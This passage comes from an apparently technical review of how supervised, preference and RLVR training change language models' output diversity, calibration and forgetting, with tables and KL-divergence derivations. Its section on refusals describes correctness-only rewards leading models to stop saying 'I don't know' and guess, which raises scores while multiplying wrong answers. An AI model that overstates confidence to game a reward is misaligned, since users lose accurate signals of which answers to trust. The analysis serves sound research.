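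The −38 for Instruct combines the effects of two supervised stages, because its supervised training started from the supervised Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had already fallen to 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's training raised the figure to 62%. The same kind of training therefore removed diversity with one dataset and restored some with another. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the data, which is plausible, but the datasets also differ in content and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

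The order of the stages also affects how much of the loss is attributed to each. DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little left by then. If the broader supervised data had come first in both, DPO might have appeared to cause most of the loss in both. When the supervised model is the baseline, as in the earlier experiments, Instruct lost nearly half its diversity during DPO and reinforcement learning combined, while Think lost almost none.

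These results rule out the general claim that diversity disappears during reinforcement learning, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure KL, so it is unclear whether the reinforcement learning stage preserved diversity while moving the model a long way or simply didn't move it far. The RL-Zero models suggest that the second possibility should be taken seriously. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered between 50% and 61% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that still performs much like its base model would probably keep most of its diversity.

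The averages also obscure a large loss on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct after DPO had added 21%. This task accounts for more than half of the average fall of 5%. Together, the results are what we would expect if reinforcement learning reduces diversity most where the reward applies directly and the model still has diversity to lose.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrows the final answers, by inserting an empty reasoning block to make the Think models skip it. On mathematics problems, this lowered accuracy but left diversity about the same, so they conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, not the format. Their summarisation results are an exception. Embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and also rose substantially on two sets of news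 articles. The summaries also got worse. An automated judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Some of the lost diversity is wrong answers, which few users would miss. A base model that gives eight different wrong answers and eight similar right ones will look less diverse once it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first over all 16 responses and then over only the correct ones. If distance also falls among the correct responses, training has made them less varied as well as removing errors.

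The next table applies this to the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
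| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

On most of these tasks, more than half of the fall in diversity remains after removing incorrect answers. Karouzos and colleagues give similar shares in their summary, except for MBPP, where their figure of 38% does not match the averages in their table. The HumanEval result rests on little evidence because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in any of its 16 attempts, so at most about 23 problems contribute to its score for correct answers.

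Each model's average also includes only the problems that model solved at least twice, so the trained model's average covers harder problems that the base model's leaves out. If correct solutions to harder problems vary more, the table understates the narrowing.

Losing diversity among correct answers measurably reduces the accuracy gained by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On MATH algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and a majority vote over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the other model. Variety among wrong answers can also help, because scattered mistakes are less likely to outvote the right answer.

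Preference training looks better under a different way of combining quality and diversity. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) turned 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks by describing the input and letting the model choose the program's purpose. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test. Models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning beat both base and supervised models on a score that rewarded programs for being both valid and different from one another. Among valid programs alone, they produced more duplicates than the supervised models, but they scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid.

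Preference training increased the number of usable, different programs in a set of 32, which matters to someone choosing among them. Variety fell among the valid programs alone, which is the more relevant result for measuring what training removed. The diversity score also calls for some caution because Shypula and colleagues count a valid program and a failed one as a fully different pair. A set with 16 copies of one working program and 16 failures would score 0.52, while 32 copies of the working program would score 0.

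Their creative-writing score multiplies the difference between two stories by the judged quality of each. Two stories with quality 0.5 and difference 0.8 score 0.20, and two with quality 0.9 and difference 0.4 score 0.32. A model can therefore halve the variety of its stories and still score higher. They found that preference-tuned models had higher combined scores than supervised ones but lower diversity when quality was left out.

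Some of Olmo 3's largest losses of diversity were also on open-ended tasks, where no checker can separate mistakes from legitimate alternatives. On story prompts, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective responses to 2.6 in both final models. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, embedding distance fell by 78% in each. An automated judge nevertheless preferred the trained models' answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time on both tasks. This training probably helped users who read one answer, but it likely hurts those who want several different stories, or a population that hears the same view of a disputed question. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures cannot show whether any views disappeared, or which ones.

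### One attempt and many attempts

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often measure how much narrowing hurts performance with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems, so it can fall at large k even when average accuracy rises.

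Suppose a base model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and a 1% chance of solving each of 20 others. Training raises the 20% to 95% and lowers the 1% to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 76% |
| 16 | 81% | 80% |
| 256 | 98% | 80% |

The models look equal at 16 attempts, and it is clear only from the last row that one of them can no longer solve a fifth of the problems. We therefore can't infer what happens at large k from results at small k.

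Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yue, Chen and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, for the finding that base models overtake RLVR-trained models when both get many attempts at each problem. The interpretation of this result is disputed. One view is that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, while losing some rare successes. Another is that many of the successes that appear only after many attempts are luck. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 99% of the time, and a model can also reach a correct short numerical answer through faulty reasoning.

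That objection applies much less to formal proofs, since a guess will rarely pass a proof checker. The theorem prover that Kruszewski and colleagues trained still lost coverage at 256 attempts, so luck cannot fully explain the loss. The loss also depended on which divergence they used, so rewarding correct answers doesn't inevitably cause it.

The Olmo 3 results stop at 16 attempts, where they mostly fit the reliability interpretation. The next table compares the Instruct model before and after its reinforcement learning stage.

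| Task | Correct at the first attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% → 80% | 96.2% → 95.2% |
| MATH algebra | 51% → 71% | 81.6% → 81.2% |
| MATH geometry | 23% → 43% | 54.9% → 63.3% |
| HumanEval | 73% → 81% | 97.0% → 98.2% |
| MBPP | 33% → 38% | 53.6% → 53.2% |
| IFEval | 79% → 82% | 89.6% → 89.3% |

First-attempt accuracy rose on all six tasks, by about 20 points on each of the MATH sets. Pass@16 barely changed on five of them, so most of the gain came on problems that the model could already solve within 16 tries. On the sixth, Geometry, pass@16 rose by more than 8 points. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's output, both measures fell.

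Supervised training can also produce a crossover, in which the model that does better on the first attempt does worse over many attempts. On MATH algebra, the supervised Think model was right 76% of the time on the first attempt but reached only 79% in 16 attempts, while the supervised Instruct model rose from 56% to 83%. Karouzos and colleagues also cite Dang and colleagues (2025), who found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@k. A finished reasoning model may therefore do worse than its base model at large k because of supervised training rather than RLVR. Separating the two effects requires also testing the checkpoint from just before RLVR began.

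## Does the model's confidence still match its accuracy?

Preference training tends to leave a model more confident than its accuracy justifies, though supervised fine-tuning can cause much of this overconfidence beforehand. RLVR also raises confidence, but accuracy often rises faster, so calibration error, as usually measured, can fall. The result also depends on which kind of confidence researchers measure.

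### Calibration and calibration error

A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and the accuracy and confidence are averages within the bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers.

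| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 45% | 50% | 0.015 |
| Middle | 30 | 75% | 70% | 0.015 |
| High | 40 | 95% | 80% | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.09. Overall confidence is 74% and overall accuracy is 68%, a gap of 0.06. This gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the low bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the others. The ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap.

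A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. If the model had attached 68% confidence to all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a user tell which answers to trust. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for uninformative confidence and 1 for a perfect ranking. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC cannot replace ECE.

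### Three kinds of confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where each answer is one token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain that without visible options the probability is split among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Length also lowers the probability. If a model gives each token in a 500-token solution a probability of 99.9%, the whole solution has a probability of only 61%. Researchers often correct for length by averaging per token, which gives 99.9% again, but that average measures how predictable the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be right.

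A second kind of confidence is agreement among samples. Researchers draw several responses, extract the final answers and use the share that match as the confidence. *CARE-RFT* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty, computes ECE from repeated samples. Agreement groups together all the wordings and lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer, but it requires extra sampling.

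The third kind is confidence stated in words, such as "I am 80% sure". Most users see only this, along with hedging and refusals.

Measures of a model's confidence can differ widely for the same answer. After generating a derivation that ends in 42, a model may assign almost 100% probability to 42 as its final answer, even if only half of its separate attempts reach 42. Its output may also include "I am 90% sure" because that is a common phrase. A result about one measure may therefore not apply to the others.

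### Why pretraining rewards calibration

Consider again a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right for 70% and B for 30%. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average pretraining loss on the correct answers is

−0.7 · log q − 0.3 · log(1 − q)

The average log loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, because the loss is large in the 30% of cases where the model gave the truth a probability of 1%. The average correctness reward, 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, rises linearly to its maximum at q = 1. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes the same point about RLVR: its reward depends only on correctness, so nothing in the objective discourages confident errors.

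A KL penalty keeps the policy from becoming certain. Answering A earns 0.4 more reward on average than answering B, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A by exp(0.4/β). The next table shows the results when the reference is perfectly calibrated.

| β | Probability of A | Accuracy | ECE | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 58% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 0.08 | 0.015 |
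| 0.4 | 86% | 65% | 0.16 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.318 |
| No penalty | 100% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.357 |

As with entropy, the earliest drift has the largest effect per nat. The first 0.015 nats are 4% of the total KL but cause a quarter of the total calibration error.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that, without an entropy term, any distribution over correct responses earns the full reward. They also state that a policy that maximises accuracy this way must put all its probability on a single correct response, but their proof doesn't support this stronger claim. Maximising accuracy pushes the model towards certainty when it is unsure and one answer is more likely than the rest, which is when a user most needs an accurate probability.

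### Preference training and the stage before it

Kadavath and colleagues studied pretrained models from Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, including tests designed to trip models up. Calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But it was sensitive to format, and got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

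The same paper briefly tested models after preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness. These looked badly overconfident, but raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely repaired their calibration curves on three evaluations. This change divides the log-odds between any two answers by 2.5, so 99% confidence in one of two answers becomes 86%. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the models must still have held most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

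The formula for the optimal policy suggests how a single temperature could restore calibration. Take three groups of two-answer questions on which a calibrated reference gives the better answer 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Training to the optimum at β = 0.1 with a correctness reward raises these figures to 92%, 99% and 99.996%. A temperature of 5.7 then lowers them to 60%, 70% and 86%. One temperature works for all three groups because the better answer's lead in reward grows roughly in line with its log-odds in the reference, so training multiplies all the log-odds by a similar factor. Kadavath and colleagues' reward came from human preferences, which need not follow this pattern, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

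OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after preference training, and calibration was worse afterwards. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

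These comparisons don't show which stage of training made calibration worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the stages separately on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They measured confidence in the next token of ordinary text, in the first token of names in Wikipedia articles, and in multiple-choice answers. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions generally worsened calibration, and more training usually worsened it further. Alpaca, a dataset generated by a GPT model, worsened it more than OpenAssistant, a more varied dataset written by volunteers. Three epochs of reinforcement learning on the Alpaca-trained model did not make calibration significantly worse.

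This resembles the Olmo 3 results on diversity, where supervised training on a narrow dataset also caused most of the loss. But Zhu and colleagues' experiment was a weak test of reinforcement learning. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They had already found that LoRA limits the harm from supervised training, often to ECE changes of about 0.001 per epoch. Calibration may have survived the reinforcement learning stage because LoRA limited the harm there too, or because the model hadn't moved far. Their result doesn't contradict Kadavath and colleagues, who compared a preference-trained model with pretrained ones and used different training data and a different reward.

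### Does RLVR make models overconfident?

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, in its non-thinking mode, on mathematics problems for about 120 steps with β = 0. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence by summing only the ECE terms where confidence exceeded accuracy. They report that this score rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME24, but in their results table those figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows a larger rise for AIME24 alone, from 0.431 to 0.505.

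The next table shows the five-benchmark averages for token probabilities and for confidence stated in words.

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49% → 60% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated in words | 46% → 57% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

For token probabilities, ECE fell but the second score rose. Ma and colleagues added the second score because better accuracy alone can lower ECE. But the values they report for token probabilities don't fit their definition of the score, which leaves out some of the terms in ECE and so can never be larger than ECE. The reported score is larger both before and after training. They may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total. If so, the answers that were already overconfident became more so,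 even though the average error over all answers fell.

The overall gap between confidence and accuracy also shrank. On AIME24, confidence rose by about 10 points and accuracy by 15, from 27.5% to 42.5%. The confidence figures are probably averages per token, because the printed formula multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in a response, which would give values far below 0.98 for most long solutions. If so, more predictable wording could account for part of the increase in confidence.

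The run therefore shows clearly that confidence rose, but not that the gap between confidence and accuracy widened. The fall in AUROC for stated confidence is better evidence of a loss. At 0.532, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Some of this fall may have occurred because the errors that remained after training were harder to recognise.

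ECE also fell in most of Ma and colleagues' other comparisons. It fell on all five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-14B and on four of the five for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose slightly on the fifth, AIME24, from 0.710 to 0.731. For code written by Qwen3-8B, it fell on two versions of LiveCodeBench and rose slightly on HumanEval+. Almost all these models were already badly calibrated on hard problems before RLVR. Some researchers add a calibration term to the reward, which lowers ECE, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence stays bunched on a few values.

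### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

A refusal is also a signal of low confidence, and training can remove it. If a checker gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than a refusal.

Training a model to answer more questions can raise its benchmark score while making it less reliable. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. After training, it answers all 1,000 and gets 10% of the extra 400 right. Its score rises from 30% to 34%, but its wrong answers increase from 300 to 660.

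In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on factual questions, using the confidence each model stated. They counted the questions each model left unanswered, then computed accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) only on questions that every model in the same family had attempted. The evaluation sets differed between families, so the unanswered counts are comparable only within a family.

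| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Same size, supervised on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Same size, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Same size, supervised on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Same size, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
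| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In both Qwen families, the models supervised on reasoning traces almost never declined to answer, and on the shared questions they were at most trivially more accurate than the instruction-tuned models. The reinforcement learning models were about the same, with slightly lower ECE. The loss of refusals is therefore not specific to reinforcement learning. Imitating reasoning traces that nearly always end in an answer would be enough to cause it.

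DeepSeek-R1 is the strongest example of improved calibration. Its ECE was 0.179 lower than DeepSeek-V3's, while its accuracy was only 7 points higher. If both models were overconfident throughout and had stated the same confidences, the accuracy gain alone would have lowered ECE by about 0.07, so R1's stated confidence probably became more realistic. R1 went through both supervised and reinforcement learning stages, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Tu and colleagues also report that R1's accuracy was modest on the questions it newly attempted, so the improvement on questions both models attempted doesn't describe all its answers.

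### Does calibration error follow β, training length or KL?

None of these experiments reports KL alongside calibration. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with versions of DPO that used different divergences, at β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. ECE rose during training, and rose less at larger β. The paper measured KL against reward in a separate experiment on film reviews, but plotted ECE only against training steps.

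Their ECE also measures calibration on human preferences rather than facts. The model's confidence was the relative probability it gave to each of two responses to a prompt, and it was right if it favoured the one people had preferred. DPO trains this comparison directly, so the effect of β is roughly what the optimum predicts. For the earlier 80/20 preference with an even reference, the optimal policy gives the majority's choice 82% at β = 0.9, 99% at β = 0.3 and nearly 100% at β = 0.1. The result supports the theory of amplified preferences, but it is weak evidence about whether a model's confidence in its factual answers would follow the same pattern.

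Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that would tie calibration to KL for any method of training:

ECE(policy) − ECE(reference) ≤ average over prompts of 2√(2·KL)

ECE cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once KL reaches 0.125 nats on each prompt, which is a very small drift. The bound is loose even below this level. In the 70/30 example at β = 0.4, KL is 0.074 nats and ECE rises by 0.16, while the bound allows a rise of up to 0.77.

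More seriously, the theorem is false for ECE as usually defined. The first step of the proof replaces ECE with an error calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. Errors on prompts with the same confidence can cancel out in ECE but not in this per-prompt error. In the 70/30 example, the reference model has an ECE of zero but a per-prompt error of 0.42, because each question has one right answer and the model is never certain of it. The rest of the proof correctly bounds the change in the per-prompt error, but that bound doesn't necessarily hold for the change in ECE.

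A small example breaks the bound. A reference model gives probability 1/2 to each of two answers on every question. Half its sampled answers are right, so its ECE is zero. Training then tilts the model slightly, so that it gives 51% to the right answer every time. Every answer with 51% confidence is now right, and every answer with 49% confidence is wrong. ECE is

0.51 × (1 − 0.51) + 0.49 × (0.49 − 0) = 0.49

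The KL is only 0.0002 nats, and the theorem allows a rise of 0.04 at that distance. The model has also become more useful, since its preferred answer is now always correct. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses a similar example to prove that ECE is discontinuous, because an arbitrarily small change in the model's probabilities can raise ECE from zero to almost 1/2.

Sorting answers into bins doesn't reliably prevent the jump. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 50%, so right and wrong answers fall into different bins and ECE is still 0.49. Five equal-width bins would put them together and give 0.01. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, which would give about 0.48 here, because sorting by confidence separates nearly all the wrong answers from the right ones. Real models rarely give exactly the same confidence to every question, so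 a jump this large is unlikely in practice. But the example shows that no bound based on KL alone can hold for exact ECE without further assumptions.

Smoother measures avoid the problem. Distance to calibration is the smallest average change in a model's probabilities that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the tilted example it is at most 0.01, since moving every probability back to 1/2 is enough. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this distance never changes by more than the average change in the predictions themselves. For questions with two possible answers, Pinsker's inequality limits that average change, which gives

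change in distance to calibration ≤ √(KL/2)

where KL is now the average over the prompts used to test calibration. This is a quarter of Wang and colleagues' limit and stays informative up to 2 nats. It is also fairly tight. In the 70/30 example, distance to calibration equals ECE, and at 0.074 nats the limit is 0.19 against an actual rise of 0.16.

Inferring ordinary ECE from a smooth measure requires an assumption about the model. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) proves that a small smoothed error implies a small ECE if accuracy changes gradually with confidence. The tilted model fails this condition because its accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% between 49% and 51% confidence. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead smooths the model's confidences before computing ECE.

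The KL in these limits is calculated over the distribution of answers. The KL over whole responses is at least as large, so researchers can use it instead and the limits still hold. However, it is often well above 2 nats, where the limits no longer rule anything out.

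## What does the model forget, and does KL divergence predict it?

Training on a new task often lowers a model's scores on tasks it could already do. Supervised fine-tuning usually lowers them more than reinforcement learning does. One proposed explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved, measured by KL divergence on the new task's prompts. This measure predicted forgetting very closely in a small image experiment, less closely in language models, and poorly in some later tests.

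### What counts as forgetting?

Researchers usually measure forgetting as the average drop in accuracy across several benchmarks that test tasks outside the training set. This average can hide large losses. If accuracy falls by 30 points on one benchmark and rises by 6 points on each of five others, the average change is zero.

A lower score also doesn't prove that training erased anything. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly in one attempt falls from 60% to 5%. In 64 attempts, it would still give the right answer at least once 96% of the time. A different prompt might also bring the answer back, or a little retraining might restore it much faster than a model could learn it from scratch. If none of these works, training has probably erased the knowledge.

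*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a larger model's solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to general requests with GPT-4's, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. The model had probably started to treat ordinary requests as puzzles, since a short course of arithmetic puzzles is unlikely to have erased everything it knew about other subjects. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), who attribute forgetting to models inferring the wrong task from the prompt and report that a carefully chosen prompt can recover the lost ability.

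### The alignment tax

The best-known early case is InstructGPT's "alignment tax" (Ouyang et al., 2022). The model got worse at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), commonsense completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Raising the KL coefficient lowered the reward but never fully removed the losses on SQuAD and DROP. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better. The KL penalty covered only the prompts used in preference training, so these results were an early sign that staying close to the reference model on those prompts may not protect other skills.

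### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised training when both reach the same accuracy on a new task. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, they used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. They used a simpler method for the robot. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The supervised runs used the same prompts with answers from other sources, such as DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the mathematics problems.

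Six benchmarks measured forgetting in the language model: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for popular misconceptions, MMLU for exam knowledge, IFEval for following format instructions and HumanEval for code. The robot was tested on opening and closing drawers. Dozens of models were trained with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping older skills. With reinforcement learning, older skills stayed almost unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised training, older skills declined, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

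Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The next table gives their results for the two larger models. The gain is the rise in score on the new task, and the drop is the average fall in score on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two tests of safe behaviour. A negative drop means the average score on the other tasks rose slightly.

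| Model and new task | Supervised: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Supervised training improved performance on IFEval more than GRPO did, which may explain part of its larger drop in other scores. That can't explain the Countdown results, where GRPO improved performance far more and the other scores did not fall. A smaller learning rate reduced forgetting in the supervised runs, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

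### The proposed KL law

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. Training many language models to convergence took too much compute, so they built a small substitute from two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They first trained a three-layer network on both. For the digits, the network only had to name a digit that was odd or even to match the image, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for an image of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell.

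This set-up separates accuracy from closeness to the starting model. In the first stage, the labels were random digits of the correct parity, so an ideal network would give each of the five acceptable digits a probability of 20%. Rewarding correct parity would not change this network, because all its answers would already be correct. One of the supervised datasets labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Matching those labels would move the same network by log 5, or 1.61 nats of reverse KL, without improving its accuracy.

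Forward KL on the new task, which is the average of KL(reference || policy) over digit images, was the best predictor of forgetting. A quadratic fit to forgetting against this KL explained 96% of the variance (R² = 0.96). Runs with reinforcement learning and with two different sets of supervised labels all fell on the same curve. The table compares the alternatives.

| What changed during training | R² in the image task |
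|---|---|
| Outputs, forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs, reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Outputs, squared (L2) distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Longer training and higher learning rates increase both KL and forgetting, so we would expect some correlation between the two. But they also change the weights more, and the size of that change predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. Forward KL was only slightly better than reverse KL, and Shenfeld and colleagues made this comparison only in the image task. They also rejected the idea that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes fewer weights. Many weights seemed unchanged only because the number format, bfloat16, rounded small updates away. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse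 and performance was the same.

Two further experiments tested whether KL or the training method was responsible. The first used supervised training on labels chosen to give perfect accuracy with the least KL from the starting network. This "oracle" training forgot less than reinforcement learning. The second trained a network on the outputs of another that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and the new network matched the other's balance of learning and forgetting. How much supervised training makes a network forget therefore depends on which of the many correct answers it teaches.

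In language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the remaining scatter is noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors around the curve average zero. But errors average zero in any least-squares fit with a constant term, however poor, so this isn't evidence for noise. Some other influence on forgetting could account for much of the remaining 29% of the variance. Shenfeld and colleagues did not repeat the oracle experiment with language models, where nobody can list every correct response and its probability.

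### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

On-policy training uses responses sampled from the current model, so it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues make this precise with a lemma about rejection sampling, which means drawing responses from a distribution p and discarding the wrong ones. If S is the set of correct responses and p(S) their total probability, any distribution q that gives only correct responses satisfies

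KL(q || p) = KL(q || p restricted to S) − log p(S)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. Filtering therefore gives the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL from p. In the earlier four-answer example, where the correct answers A and B had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, filtering gives a policy 0.36 nats from p, while supervised data that always gave A would lead to a policy 0.92 nats away. By the lemma, the minimum KL for perfect accuracy is large when the reference rarely succeeds, reaching 4.6 nats if it is right 1% of the time.

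The lemma concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL. This mismatch matters less because the same policy minimises both divergences at any fixed accuracy below 100%. That policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions to one another, and does the same for the incorrect answers. At 100% accuracy, forward KL is infinite if the reference ever makes a mistake.

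Shenfeld and colleagues use the lemma to argue that policy gradient training, which includes GRPO, converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to its starting point. Their proof treats each round of training as filtering the current policy and then fitting the result almost exactly. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet the proof's conditions. The result can also fail with ordinary gradient steps, even in a very simple model. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient of accuracy. Each correct answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so A, which starts ahead of B, pulls further ahead. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 4:3 to about 4:1 by 99% accuracy, and to above 10:1 by 99.9%. At 99% accuracy, the policy is about 0.43 nats from the reference, compared with a minimum of 0.31 and 0.86 for a policy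 that gives A 99% of the time. In this example, on-policy training stays closer to the reference than imitating A alone would, but it doesn't find the closest solution, and it gradually loses diversity.

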